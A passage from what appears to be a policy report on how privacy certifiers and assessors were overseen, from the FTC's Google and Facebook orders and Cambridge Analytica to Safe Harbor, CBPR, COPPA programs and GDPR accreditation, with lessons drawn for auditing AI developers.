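The review of Google applied the same seven points to email, YouTube and self-driving cars. Gray also found no sign in the redacted reports that either company had mapped where its users' data went. Such mapping is usually the central part of a privacy audit, for which Gray cites a checklist by Keith Enright, the Google lawyer to whom Ernst & Young addressed its report.

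In Gray's most telling example, Google agreed in 2012 to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Google's first assessment covered the period of that conduct, but the released version does not mention it.

The assessors could answer that they had followed the rules of their profession. The American accountants' institute publishes detailed privacy principles but only recommends them, so an assessor who uses a client's own list is still using a generally accepted procedure. This defence is probably correct, and it shifts much of the blame to the FTC, whose order said "generally accepted" without specifying further.

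Gray's evidence has limits. She called her paper a work in progress, and she could not see the redacted text, which includes at least one whole page of the Google report and might cover the Safari case. Later in 2018 she was also working for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. But her main finding does not depend on the redacted text, because the seven points and the sentences about management's criteria are in the released text.

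### The Cambridge Analytica assessment

Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through a personality quiz on Facebook. At the time, Facebook allowed outside apps to collect information about a user's friends as well as the user, so a quiz taken by a few hundred thousand people yielded the personal data of up to 87 million. Most of the collection took place in 2014.

PwC's assessment for February 2013 to February 2015 covered the period when the Cambridge Analytica data was collected. Its next assessment covered February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017. CBS News reported that Facebook executives learned during that period, in December 2015, that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated the data, and did not tell the affected users. Sixteen months later, in a report dated April 12, 2017, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users'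 privacy, according to EPIC (2018), which obtained a redacted copy. The public learned of the affair from newspapers in March 2018.

Whether PwC was at fault depends partly on whether Facebook told it what had happened, which the released report does not make clear. If Facebook said nothing, PwC could still have asked for a list of developers caught breaking the rules, an obvious request when reviewing how a platform controls outside apps. If PwC knew and still gave a clean opinion, its conduct is much harder to excuse. Gray notes that American regulators who inspected PwC's financial audits in 2011 found serious problems in more than a third of them, including too much reliance on what management said. This is a reason to take seriously the possibility that PwC was at fault, but it proves nothing about its review of Facebook.

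The scope of the reviews is better documented. In letters from 2015 and 2017, which EPIC also obtained, Facebook and PwC explained it to the FTC. Facebook (2015) described its privacy program as nine assertions supported by 61 controls, which PwC tested. PwC excluded affiliates that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls, on the grounds that the order required a program only for Facebook itself. The affiliates' names are redacted in the released letters, but Facebook had bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014.

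Separately, Facebook gave some phone makers access to profile information for a decade, in some cases including information about users' friends who believed they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC noticed Facebook was monitoring these companies poorly. Facebook replaced the monitoring control, and PwC's later tests found no exceptions. The new control may have been better, or it may only have been easier to pass. Facebook argued that the phone makers were "service providers", which the order exempted from its limits on sharing. A reviewer who accepted that argument would not have treated the access as a privacy violation.

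The order did not require Facebook to tell the assessor about known incidents. Facebook had to keep documents that called its compliance into question, but it had to produce them only for the FTC, on request. FTC staff read the assessments and wrote to Facebook about them in 2015 and 2017, but according to Facebook's replies, staff asked in both letters about companies Facebook had acquired. The same firm reviewed both Google and Facebook in the early years, so the similar weaknesses that Gray found at the two companies could come from the firm as well as from the orders. Still, the scope of the assessment and the terms of the order are enough to explain a clean report, because an honest and diligent assessor could have tested all 61 controls and found them working without learning about Cambridge Analytica.

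Facebook and PwC have said little publicly about the assessment. Both declined to comment to Insurance Journal (2019), and the FTC did not respond. In its 2017 letter to the FTC, Facebook called its privacy program industry-leading and stressed that PwC had tested how the controls applied to acquired companies.

The FTC's order was useful in another way, because it made civil penalties possible. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. Among other things, the government alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address privacy risks. PwC had been certifying that program since it began. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

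A certificate can also hinder enforcement. Gray cites a 2015 dissent in which Commissioner Ohlhausen, who had earlier objected to part of the TRUSTe case, argued that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Gray wanted the agency to state plainly that an assessment gives no such protection.

### What the 2019 settlement changed

The settlement replaced the 2012 order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put the new terms into force in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, dissented.

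| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Facebook chooses, an FTC official approves | Facebook chooses, an FTC official and a committee of independent directors approve |
| Removal of assessor | No rule | Requires a majority of the committee |
| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | No finding may rely primarily on management's assertions, and the report must identify the evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
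| Conclusion | Certify that the controls are effective | Judge whether the program is in place and effective, and identify gaps |
| Facebook's duty to the assessor | None stated | Disclose all material facts |
| Delivery to the FTC | First report, then on request | Every report, within ten days |
| Companies reviewed | Facebook | Facebook and WhatsApp |

The assessor must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, and cannot withhold any by claiming confidentiality or legal privilege. It meets the directors' privacy committee every quarter, partly without management present, so it can report an uncooperative executive to directors with the power to act. The FTC (2019) also arranged for the Justice Department to receive copies of the assessments.

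The rule on incidents seems to be a direct response to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within thirty days of confirming that an outside company has probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's terms. Under that rule, PwC would have known about Cambridge Analytica by early 2016. The deadline runs from confirmation, though, so a slow investigation delays the report.

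The new order keeps much of the old arrangement. Facebook still hires the assessor, reviews still come every two years after an initial six-month review, and nobody has to publish them. The order now lists in detail what the privacy program must contain, including yearly checks on outside developers and a written review before each new product. But Facebook still identifies the risks that its safeguards have to control for, although the assessor can report that a risk is missing.

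### The first review under the new order

Facebook's new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reviewed the six months from October 2020. Its report, more than 230 pages long, found considerable problems. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes Protiviti's view that the "key foundational elements" of an effective program were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary". Protiviti wanted a stronger separate group to oversee the product teams, which carried out the daily privacy controls on their own products.

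In a letter enclosing the report, Facebook (2021) accepted Protiviti's three general criticisms. It agreed that its privacy organisation had to become more independent, that the company needed better compliance records and that it should automate more of the work. Facebook also emphasised the "extensive access" Protiviti had received to employees and documents. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the settlement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy.

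Protiviti's report was much more critical than PwC's, probably in part because the new rules required the assessor to look for gaps. But Facebook had also just rebuilt the whole program, and any assessor would expect to find weaknesses in its first six months. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were because the released copy redacts the explanation of them. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the redactions also hide the number of documents Protiviti examined.

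In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* followed an investigation into alleged misstatements about what data developers could access between 2018 and June 2020. That conduct ended before Protiviti's first review began, so it doesn't show whether the new model works. The FTC also cited weaknesses that Protiviti had found. This is better evidence that the new reports are useful, because a regulator could act on them. Facebook, by then called Meta, disputed the FTC's power to rewrite the order without its consent. The FTC had issued a decision on that power by January 2025, according to the case timeline in its *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

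Under the order's timetable, the assessor should have completed two more reviews by mid-2025. Those reviews could show whether the company has closed the gaps, but most of the public evidence still comes from the first six months. The new model has produced a more candid report, but it is still unknown whether it has made users' data safer.

### Who writes the scope of an AI audit

An AI developer could easily draw up a list like Google's seven points. It might assert that it has a written safety policy, a team responsible for the policy, a process for identifying dangerous capabilities, and tests before each major release. An auditor could confirm every item with good evidence even if the company's engineers had been using an untested model for three months, because the policy covers releases and the company does not count internal use as a release. Facebook's use of the term "service provider"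 created a similar exemption.

More access would not solve this, because an auditor who can open any file in the company may still have no reason, or no mandate, to open the one that matters. The auditor also needs a standard written by someone else, permission to follow leads beyond it, and a right to be told about incidents the developer already knows of. The auditor must also be able to report failure, which the 2012 order did not clearly allow.

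The FTC had a precedent for controlling the scope of assessments before the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public. It had ordered Upromise, a company that helped families save for college, to obtain assessments after an earlier privacy case. In 2017 the government alleged that Upromise had submitted assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". According to Gray, the resulting order required the FTC to approve the assessor and the scope and design of the assessment in advance.

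Whoever approves the scope of an AI audit would need to know enough about the technology to notice what the developer had left out. FTC staff noticed the issue of companies Facebook had acquired, but did not ask about outside apps in their letters. A regulator could make a similar mistake with AI, so the auditor should be able to widen the approved scope during the audit, and the developer should not be able to narrow it.

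## Who oversees the certifiers and polices false claims

Suppose two photo-sharing companies display the same privacy seal. The first never applied for it and copied the image from another website. The second applied and passed, but its certifier had only glanced at its privacy policy. Anyone could catch the first company by checking the list of certified companies. The second company is on the list, so someone would have to examine the certifier's work to find the problem.

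In the United States, the FTC both polices false claims and supervises certifiers, but it has done far more of the policing. Since 2009 it has charged at least 23 companies with claiming a membership they did not have, while it has taken action against only three certifiers: ControlScan, TRUSTe and a children's program run by the company Aristotle.

### False claims under the US-EU Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor members certified themselves, so the Department of Commerce's public list was the main thing a European customer could check. In October 2008 Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, downloaded the list and examined every entry. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, removed the entries that failed each test in turn:

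| Test | Entries left |
|---|---|
| On the list | 1,597 |
| A current member, after removing duplicates and companies without European data | 1,109 |
| Has a privacy policy that mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Tells consumers which outside body settles disputes | 646 |
| Uses a dispute service that consumers can afford | 539 |
| Passes the remaining tests, mainly that anyone can read the policy online | 348 |

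That same month, the department told a workshop in Brussels that nearly 1,700 organisations had certified. Even the 348 had been tested on only one of the seven Safe Harbor principles, enforcement, which they passed. Only 54 of them had extended their promises to every category of personal data they handled.

Most of these failures concerned paperwork, and Connolly did not examine what any company did with data. But the paperwork mattered legally, because the FTC might be unable to act against a member that published no policy.

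Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed to be members. More than half of the claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest dated from 2003. Outside certification had not prevented this. Of the 206 organisations, 36 were also in a private Safe Harbor seal program such as TRUSTe's, and the certifier could have discovered the lapse by checking the government's list. The true number was probably higher, since Connolly started from that list and would have missed most companies that had never joined.

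In 2008 Connolly saw no sign that American authorities had acted on any of this. In October 2009 the FTC announced settlements with six companies, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009). Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* explains that all six had once been members and had let their certification lapse while their privacy policies still claimed it. The settlements prohibited them from making such claims again.

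The cases did not stop false claims. In October 2013 Galexia told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but that the level of false claims remained high. The FTC settled with twelve more companies in January 2014, some of which had claimed membership for up to eight years after it expired. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Urgent call for reform or closure of the APEC Cross Border Privacy* (2014), a letter that Connolly signed with five other groups, puts the number of false claims reported to the FTC in 2013 and 2014 at over 850.

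Safe Harbor ended because of concerns about US surveillance rather than false claims. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. In October 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor, ruling that the European Commission had approved it without establishing that American law protected Europeans' data adequately. US national security requirements overrode Safe Harbor's rules, and Europeans had no effective legal remedy against the surveillance.

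The court said it did not need to examine the content of the privacy principles. It did not hold that self-certification was unlawful in itself, but it said such a system is reliable only if someone can detect and punish violations in practice. The court would therefore probably have invalidated Safe Harbor even if its membership list had been perfect.

### False claims of Cross-Border Privacy Rules certification

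Companies also claimed Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) certificates that no accountability agent had given them. In December 2014, eighteen months after the system got its first agent, the Foundation reported in its letter that false claims of membership outnumbered real ones. Consumers could not easily tell which claims were true. APEC and TRUSTe published conflicting lists of certified companies, and neither list gave expiry dates.

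In May 2016 the FTC (2016) announced a settlement with Vipvape, a maker of hand-held vaporizers. The company had claimed on its website to take part in the CBPR system, but no accountability agent had certified it. The settlement prohibited Vipvape from misrepresenting its membership of any privacy or security program, and the FTC (2016) made the order final that June. Vipvape paid nothing, but each later violation of the order could cost it up to $16,000.

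In July 2016 the FTC sent warning letters to 28 companies that claimed to participate in the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Issues Warning Letters 28 Companies Claiming Participation APEC CBPR System* (2016). In February 2017 it settled with three more: Sentinel Labs and Vir2us, which sold security software, and SpyChatter, which ran a private messaging app. The FTC said that none of the three had ever been certified. Sentinel Labs had also falsely claimed to be in a TRUSTe program.

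### Why a false badge is easier to prosecute

The FTC needed a copy of Vipvape's website and confirmation that no agent had certified the company to prove that Vipvape had deceived its visitors. The FTC did not have to enter the company's offices or judge how well it protected data.

A case against a lax certifier takes much more work. The regulator must obtain the certifier's internal records and then show that its reviews fell short of a promise or a legal standard, which may use a term as vague as "comprehensive". The FTC's case against TRUSTe avoided most of this difficulty because, like a false-badge case, it depended on yes-or-no questions: whether TRUSTe had carried out yearly reviews and whether it was a non-profit. Anyone could have spotted the false non-profit claim, and Connolly's 2008 study pointed it out six years before the FTC brought charges. New York's case over TRUSTe's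 scans of children's websites depended on the quality of the reviews, and the investigation took well over a year.

False claims of certification are easy to prosecute, so a regulator may settle for that charge even when there is a more serious one. The games company Miniclip joined the children's privacy program of the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in 2009, and CARU expelled it in 2015. According to the FTC, Miniclip continued to claim membership until mid-2019. In 2020 the FTC ordered Miniclip to stop making such claims but did not charge it with violating the children's privacy law, COPPA.

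In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra Regarding Miniclip and the COPPA Safe Harbors*, Chopra (2020) supported the order but complained that the reasons for the expulsion were still secret. He warned that the FTC has only five years to seek civil penalties and could lose the chance if it was slow to learn of expulsions. A critic in IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated* could not understand why the agency had not pursued the underlying violations. One possible reason is that Miniclip broke only the program's guidelines, which can be stricter than the law, but outsiders have no way to find out.

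Policing false claims stops companies from falsely claiming to belong to a scheme, but it doesn't make actual members follow its rules. If the FTC had removed every false Safe Harbor claim in 2008, 761 of the 1,109 current members would still have failed Connolly's basic tests.

### The FTC and the children's programs

An organisation that wants to certify children's sites under COPPA sends the FTC its guidelines, a comparison of those guidelines with the law, and a description of its business model and the technology it will use to assess members. The FTC asks for public comments and then decides. Approval has no end date, which Chopra criticised as "lifetime approval".

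After that, the FTC depended mainly on an annual report from each program. Until 2025 the report had to contain only a combined summary of the program's assessments, any disciplinary action, and any parental consent methods the program had approved. It did not have to name the members. The programs had to keep complaints and individual assessments for three years, and the FTC could ask for them. Chopra's office concluded from the annual reports that programs expelled members extremely rarely.

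The FTC could revoke its approval of a program, but in two decades it came close only once. It had approved Aristotle's program in 2012. Early in 2021 it warned Aristotle that the program might not be monitoring its members sufficiently. Aristotle's answer did not satisfy the FTC's staff, who said they would recommend revocation. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and its members lost their favourable legal treatment. The FTC announced the departure that August without explaining what Aristotle had failed to check, so parents could not tell which certified sites might have been unsafe.

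Aristotle's case shows that the threat of revocation can work. But TRUSTe kept its approval despite more than 1,000 missed reviews across its programs and New York's findings about its scans, which suggests that the FTC seldom looked closely.

The FTC's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires each program to give the FTC more information. In its annual report, the program must name its members, the sites and services it has approved, and the members that have left. It must also include copies of consumers' complaints about violations, explain how it decides whether to discipline a member, and disclose whether it sells members other services, such as training. Every three years it must describe the technology it uses to assess members. If the FTC had received this information in 2015, it would have learned within about a year that Miniclip had left CARU's program.

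The public can see only the lists of members and certified sites, which make false claims easier to catch and help people make sense of confusing seals. Truth in Advertising (2024), an American consumer group, pointed out that the kidSAFE program used three nearly identical seals, only one of which meant that a product complied with COPPA.

The FTC declined to publish the programs' assessments of their members. It said the assessments might contain confidential information, and that a program might avoid recording problems if it knew the public would read about them. The second reason is serious, but it applies to assessments of individual members. The FTC could still publish its own findings about how well each program works.

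The duty to report discipline also has a gap, because a program need not report a violation it finds if the member corrects it promptly. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which runs one of the programs, had argued that reporting every correction would discourage companies from joining. That is plausible, but it means that when a program reports no disciplinary cases, readers can't tell whether it is lenient or very good at getting problems fixed.

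The FTC also asked whether it should write rules on conflicts of interest. One commenter objected that programs sell compliance advice to the companies they oversee, a practice Chopra had wanted to restrict in 2020. When Aristotle left, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had said there was "a clear conflict of interest" because website operators fund the programs that police them. But in 2025 the FTC decided that the new reports would let it monitor the programs well enough. It added no rules on conflicts, and its approval of a program still has no end date.

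### Governments and accountability agents

Accountability agents must reapply for recognition at regular intervals. Under the original APEC system, an applicant submitted a table that matched its program to the CBPR requirements. The Joint Oversight Panel, made up of government officials, reviewed the application and made a recommendation. The member governments then decided by consensus whether to accept it.

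TRUSTe was the first to apply, in December 2012, and the panel recommended it two months later. TRUSTe had filled the table with quotations from its own rules instead of answering yes or no. Nigel Waters, a privacy advocate who had seen the documents through the Australian government's consultation, then checked the table with colleagues from the Australian Privacy Foundation. Waters (2013), in *APEC Cross Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system*, reports that TRUSTe's program fell short of at least 21 requirements and omitted 13 of them entirely. The panel had seen TRUSTe's standard client contract and its arrangements for avoiding conflicts of interest, but left them out of its report as proprietary.

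The objections had some effect. The panel issued an addendum in April 2013 and another report in June, and TRUSTe promised to write separate requirements for its APEC program. The new requirements included rules on data breaches, staff training and prompt handling of complaints, all of which Waters and his colleagues had found missing. But the governments approved TRUSTe on June 25, before it had made all the promised changes. Waters (2013) told APEC officials in *The APEC Cross Border Privacy Rules system* that the panel had "taken on trust" many of TRUSTe's assurances.

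A year later, a committee of the Foundation opposed the renewal of TRUSTe's recognition. Connolly chaired it, and its members included Waters and the law professor Graham Greenleaf. The Australian Privacy Foundation's *Submission opposing the 2014 renewal of recognition of TRUSTe* (2014) lists requirements that TRUSTe's rules still lacked, such as a duty to answer people's requests for their own data within a reasonable time. The panel had already replied to this criticism by citing one of TRUSTe's rules, but the committee found that the rule covered only TRUSTe's Safe Harbor members. For another gap, the panel had cited a section that, according to the committee, did not exist. If the committee's account is accurate, the panel had not read TRUSTe's rules carefully, but the account comes from critics and may not show the panel's case at its best.

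The committee also complained that four of the first five certified companies had excluded important activities from their certificates. IBM's, for example, did not cover its cloud services or mobile apps. It also objected that the investment firm Accel Partners was the largest owner of TRUSTe and of two of the five companies, Yodlee and Lynda.com, although APEC's rules prohibited an agent from certifying a related entity. Sharing an investor may not make two companies legally "related", but a supervisor should examine the connection, and the committee said the panel had avoided the question.

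TRUSTe's recognition was due for renewal by the end of June 2014, but the panel's report is dated December 29, according to the list of documents under APEC's *TrustArc JOP Recommendation Report 2024*. While the panel was considering the matter, the FTC announced its case over TRUSTe's missed reviews. According to the Foundation's letter, TRUSTe had not disclosed the missed reviews in either its first application or its renewal request. The panel therefore learned from another regulator that the agent it supervised had broken its promises. TRUSTe kept its recognition and was still an accountability agent in 2024, under the name TrustArc.

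Supervisors now receive better information. In 2013, Waters objected that TRUSTe planned to mix complaints about CBPR members with those about its other clients. TRUSTe (2024) reports CBPR complaints separately and counts 150 in the year to February 2023, 51 of which it closed on procedural grounds, such as a complaint that was just random typing. In its *APEC Renewal Application 2024* (2024), TrustArc promises to tell the panel whenever a former consulting client becomes certified. An agent's term is now two years, according to the Global CBPR Forum (2024). But the agent still prepares most of the information its supervisor sees, as Facebook did for its assessor.

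### Accreditation under the GDPR

European law requires separate approval of the certification criteria and the certifier. A data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Board for a seal valid across the Union, first approves the criteria. A national accreditation body, the data protection authority or both then check the certifier's independence and competence against ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for certifiers. A certifier that substituted its own weaker requirements, as TRUSTe did under the APEC system, would break the terms of its accreditation.

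The supervisor also has stronger powers. Guarda and Vardanian explain that it can suspend or withdraw accreditation during the five-year term, and that the authority can withdraw an individual company's certificate. Under Article 43 of the regulation, the certifier must give the authority its reasons for granting or withdrawing each certificate. Article 83 allows fines on certifiers of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A European authority can therefore go beyond a warning without putting a certifier out of business.

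An authority can also have a conflict of interest if it writes a certification scheme itself. Luxembourg's authority wrote the first scheme that European regulators approved under the GDPR, and critics objected that the regulation did not explicitly allow authorities to do so. The European Data Protection Board accepted the practice as long as the authority acts impartially, but an authority still has a reason to keep quiet if its own scheme works badly.

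| | Children's programs | Accountability agents | GDPR certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | FTC | APEC governments, now also the Global CBPR Forum | Accreditation body, data protection authority or both |
| Length of approval | No end date | One year at first, now two | Five years |
| What the supervisor regularly sees | An annual report, which names members since 2025 | Applications, conflict policies and complaint statistics | Reasons for each certificate |
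| Sanctions | Revocation, or a deception case | Loss of recognition, or a deception case in the United States | Suspension, withdrawal or fines |
| Record | One program left under threat of revocation | TRUSTe changed some rules and kept its recognition | Too short to judge |

The European model seems to have the best design, but its first scheme dates only from 2022. A certifier accredited that year would first come up for renewal in 2027.

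### Registering or inspecting AI auditors

False claims should be a small problem in AI auditing, because anyone could compare the claims of a handful of developers with a public list of audits. A developer is more likely to make a claim that is true but vague, such as "independently audited". The list should therefore give the scope, model version and expiry date of each audit. Supervising the auditors will be harder, and governments could do it in two different ways.

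Under a registry, an auditor files its name, owners, qualifications and perhaps its methods with a public office. Suppose a registered auditor certifies that a developer tested every model for dangerous capabilities before its staff used it. A customer could look up the auditor and confirm that it exists and that the developer does not own it. But the customer would learn nothing about the quality of the audit, because the office, like APEC's panel, would know mainly what the auditor had told it.

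An inspecting body would review the auditor's files. It might find that the developer had used forty versions of its models that year and that the auditor had checked only six, which the developer had chosen. It would then conclude that the evidence did not support the certificate, even if all six versions had passed.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, inspects financial auditors. Every year it visits the firms that have more than 100 public companies as clients, and it visits most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select particular audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes a report on each firm, and it can fine firms, bar individual accountants or cancel a firm's registration. It is funded mainly by fees on public companies and brokers, so it does not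 depend on the auditors' goodwill.

The board's reports name the audit firm but not the clients whose audits were deficient. This largely addresses the FTC's concern about publishing assessments, because readers learn which auditors are careless without learning any client's secrets. Clients would be harder to keep anonymous in AI, since readers could easily work out which developer a report concerned if the auditor had only two clients.

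Inspection does not guarantee good audits, as the board's findings on PwC in 2011 show. Its inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so the failure rate across all of PwC's audits was probably lower than the one they found. Still, the public knows about these failures only because the board inspected the work, and none of the privacy supervisors published anything comparable.

An inspectorate for AI audits would have to work faster than the accounting board, which usually reads the files after the auditor has issued its opinion. An AI audit may be out of date within weeks, so inspectors should sometimes join one in progress, while the auditor still has access and can repeat a test. The inspectors would need about as much expertise as the auditors, so the inspectorate would be hiring from the same few hundred people.

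A supervisor that only reads audit files will also miss any risk the audit standard leaves out, so it should test some certified models itself. New York discovered TRUSTe's failures in a similar way, by starting with the websites of TRUSTe's clients.

### Withdrawing recognition when there are few auditors

When Aristotle left, six other children's programs remained, so its members could apply elsewhere. But when the Foundation opposed TRUSTe's renewal in 2014, TRUSTe was the only accountability agent in the CBPR system. Refusing it would have left no one to certify new companies or renew existing certificates. There is no evidence that this influenced the panel, but any supervisor in that position would have a strong reason to be lenient. Ten years later, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei still had only one agent each.

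The same thing has happened in accounting. Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, which reduced the number of large international accounting firms from five to four. (The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.) In 2005 another of the four, KPMG, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers believed the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three firms.

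AI auditing could have this problem from the beginning. Suppose the law requires an audit of biological risks before a developer releases a model, and only one recognised auditor can do it. If the supervisor withdrew that auditor's recognition, either every developer would have to delay its releases or the government would have to waive the rule. The auditor and the developers would know this, so they would not take the threat of withdrawal seriously.

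A supervisor needs sanctions that it can realistically use. It could fine the auditor, publish its findings, or bar the individuals responsible while letting their colleagues continue. It could also withdraw recognition for one type of audit, or stop the auditor from taking new clients until it has corrected its methods. For serious failures, a government institute could repeat the most important tests and take over urgent audits for a few months. If the supervisor withdraws recognition entirely, it has to decide what happens to the auditor's existing certificates. Cancelling them all at once would punish developers that had done nothing wrong, but if they stayed in force, the public would be relying on work that the supervisor no longer trusts. The supervisor could instead set a short deadline for a new audit under each certificate, starting with the riskiest models.

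## Why few companies signed up

Most companies never applied to any of the privacy schemes, and a certifier has no influence over companies that don't apply, however strict its reviews are.

Uptake, the share of eligible companies that hold a certificate, is a better measure of a scheme's reach than the member counts certifiers usually report. In July 1999, by the FTC's count, TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees and BBBOnLine had 42. Ten months later, TRUSTe had more than 1,200 sites and BBBOnLine had more than 450. But when FTC staff examined a random sample of 335 busy sites in early 2000, only about 8% displayed a privacy seal of any kind.

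A scheme's apparent size also depends on whether one counts sites, companies or subsidiaries. BBBOnLine's 450 sites belonged to 244 companies. When the Global CBPR system opened in June 2025, roughly 100 companies were certified. They covered more than 2,000 separate entities, because a parent company can include its subsidiaries.

Deciding which companies were eligible is harder. The FTC's sample left out sites with fewer than 39,000 visitors a month. Among 91 of the 100 busiest sites, 45% had a seal, while TRUSTe's members made up 0.17% of the half a million popular sites that Edelman studied. Many of the sites in Edelman's study may have had little reason to apply. In the CBPR system, a company can apply only where governments have recognised an accountability agent, according to CIPL's *Global CBPR & Global PRP Systems Playbook* (2026), a guide from a law firm's think tank. METI's *Global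 Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR)*, a page from Japan's economy ministry, lists Australia, Canada and Mexico as members, but none of them has an agent. The absence of Australian companies is therefore not evidence that they don't want certificates.

The largest scheme considered here is PrivacyMark, which the Japanese foundation JIPDEC has run since 1998. Any enterprise based in Japan may apply, according to JIPDEC's *The PrivacyMark System* (2026). JIPDEC's *プライバシーマーク付与事業者情報* (2026) shows 17,788 holders. Japan has more than three million businesses, so even this scheme has reached less than 0.6% of them.

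| Scheme | Date | Certified | Share of a wider group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any website seal | Early 2000 | | 45% of the busiest sites, 8% of the random sample | FTC |
| TRUSTe | January 1998 | 28 sites | | Edelman |
| TRUSTe | January 2000 | 1,467 sites | | Edelman |
| TRUSTe | January 2006 | 1,554 sites | 0.17% of popular sites | Edelman |
| CPA WebTrust | May 2000 | 28 sites | | FTC |
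| BBBOnLine privacy seal | By 2009 | 631 certificates ever issued | 0.05% of popular sites | Edelman |
| CBPR, all countries | March 2026 | About 130 companies | Far below 0.1% | Global CBPR Forum |
| CBPR, Japan | June 2025 | 4 organisations | Far below 0.1% | METI |
| PrivacyMark | March 2026 | 17,788 companies | Below 0.6% | JIPDEC |

The CBPR total is an estimate based on the Forum's statement that participation grew by 30% in nine months. The Forum's annual report does not break the total down by country, but an older APEC directory, with entries up to 2024, gives an idea of the distribution. Of the directory's first 33 companies in alphabetical order, 27 were certified in the United States, three in South Korea, two in Japan and one in Singapore.

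Guarda and Vardanian wrote in the *Comparative Law Review* in 2024 that certification under Article 42 of the GDPR had not yet become popular, though they gave no total for the number of certificates. Part of the reason is that the first scheme was only two years old.

### Cost, delay and strictness

Delay is a better explanation than price for why BBBOnLine had fewer members than TRUSTe, because their top fees were similar. In July 1999 BBBOnLine had more than 300 applications waiting, about seven for every licence it had granted. By May 2000 it had certified only 244 companies. Some applicants may have failed or given up, but early demand was clearly more than BBBOnLine could handle.

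According to Edelman, BBBOnLine was slow partly because it was strict, so it is hard to tell how much each of these kept companies from signing up. By the time it closed the privacy seal to new applicants, the backlog was apparently gone and the program had too few members.

The American website seals fit the idea that strictness deters companies. CPA WebTrust, with its quarterly audits, had 28 sites in May 2000, when TRUSTe had over 1,200. The Better Business Bureau's general reliability seal involved less scrutiny than its privacy seal and had about 50,000 members.

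Strictness explains the newer schemes less well. The CBPR questionnaire is not very hard to pass, since the agent helps an applicant fix whatever falls short, yet only about 130 companies have passed. PrivacyMark has far more members, even though it also requires an outside assessment. Strictness probably matters most when a certificate brings a company little benefit, because even a modest burden then outweighs it.

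### Legal benefits and overlapping rules

Companies may gain little from a certificate because the law gives them no reason to have one, as was true of the first website seals. But the children's programs did offer a legal advantage, and Reyes and colleagues still found certificates for only 4% of the apps they tested, though they may have missed some.

Japan is a better test, because its government accepts CBPR certification as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad. JIPDEC issued the first Japanese certificate in December 2016, and eight and a half years later there were four. JIPDEC had certified more than 17,000 companies under PrivacyMark, so distrust of the certifier or its inexperience probably don't explain the low number.

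JIPDEC's *グローバル越境プライバシールール（GCBPR）システムの普及促進に関する調査業務 調査報告書* (2025), a study of how to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, asked companies about their international data transfers. Of the 634 companies that gave usable answers, 355 said they sent no personal data abroad. That figure is probably too high, because some companies interviewed later had not realised that using a foreign cloud service could count as a transfer.

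Companies that sent data abroad had legal ways to do it without CBPR certification. Of the 272 that answered a question about their legal basis, 74% relied on people's consent and 44% on individual contracts (they could choose more than one answer). Many still found foreign rules hard to follow, a problem the certification is meant to reduce, but their existing arrangements were good enough to keep using.

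JIPDEC also interviewed nine companies, one of which already had a CBPR certificate. The most common reason for not applying was seeing no need to, followed by not knowing about or understanding the system. Some companies could not see what they would get for the money. Several users of cloud services thought the provider should be certified instead. Only one of the nine knew that the authorities publish the names of certified companies, so the list can't have given those companies much publicity.

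Nine interviews are a small sample. JIPDEC drew many of its survey participants from its own mailing list, so awareness among other Japanese companies is probably even lower. CIPL expects certificates to become more useful as more countries and companies take part, which also gives each company a reason to wait for others to join.

### Customers who ask for a certificate

Website seals relied on consumers to reward certified companies. Consumers worried about privacy, and the FTC cited a survey in which 57% of internet users had decided against using or buying from a retail site because they were unsure what it would do with their information. But worried shoppers could leave without asking for a seal, and the site might never find out why they left.

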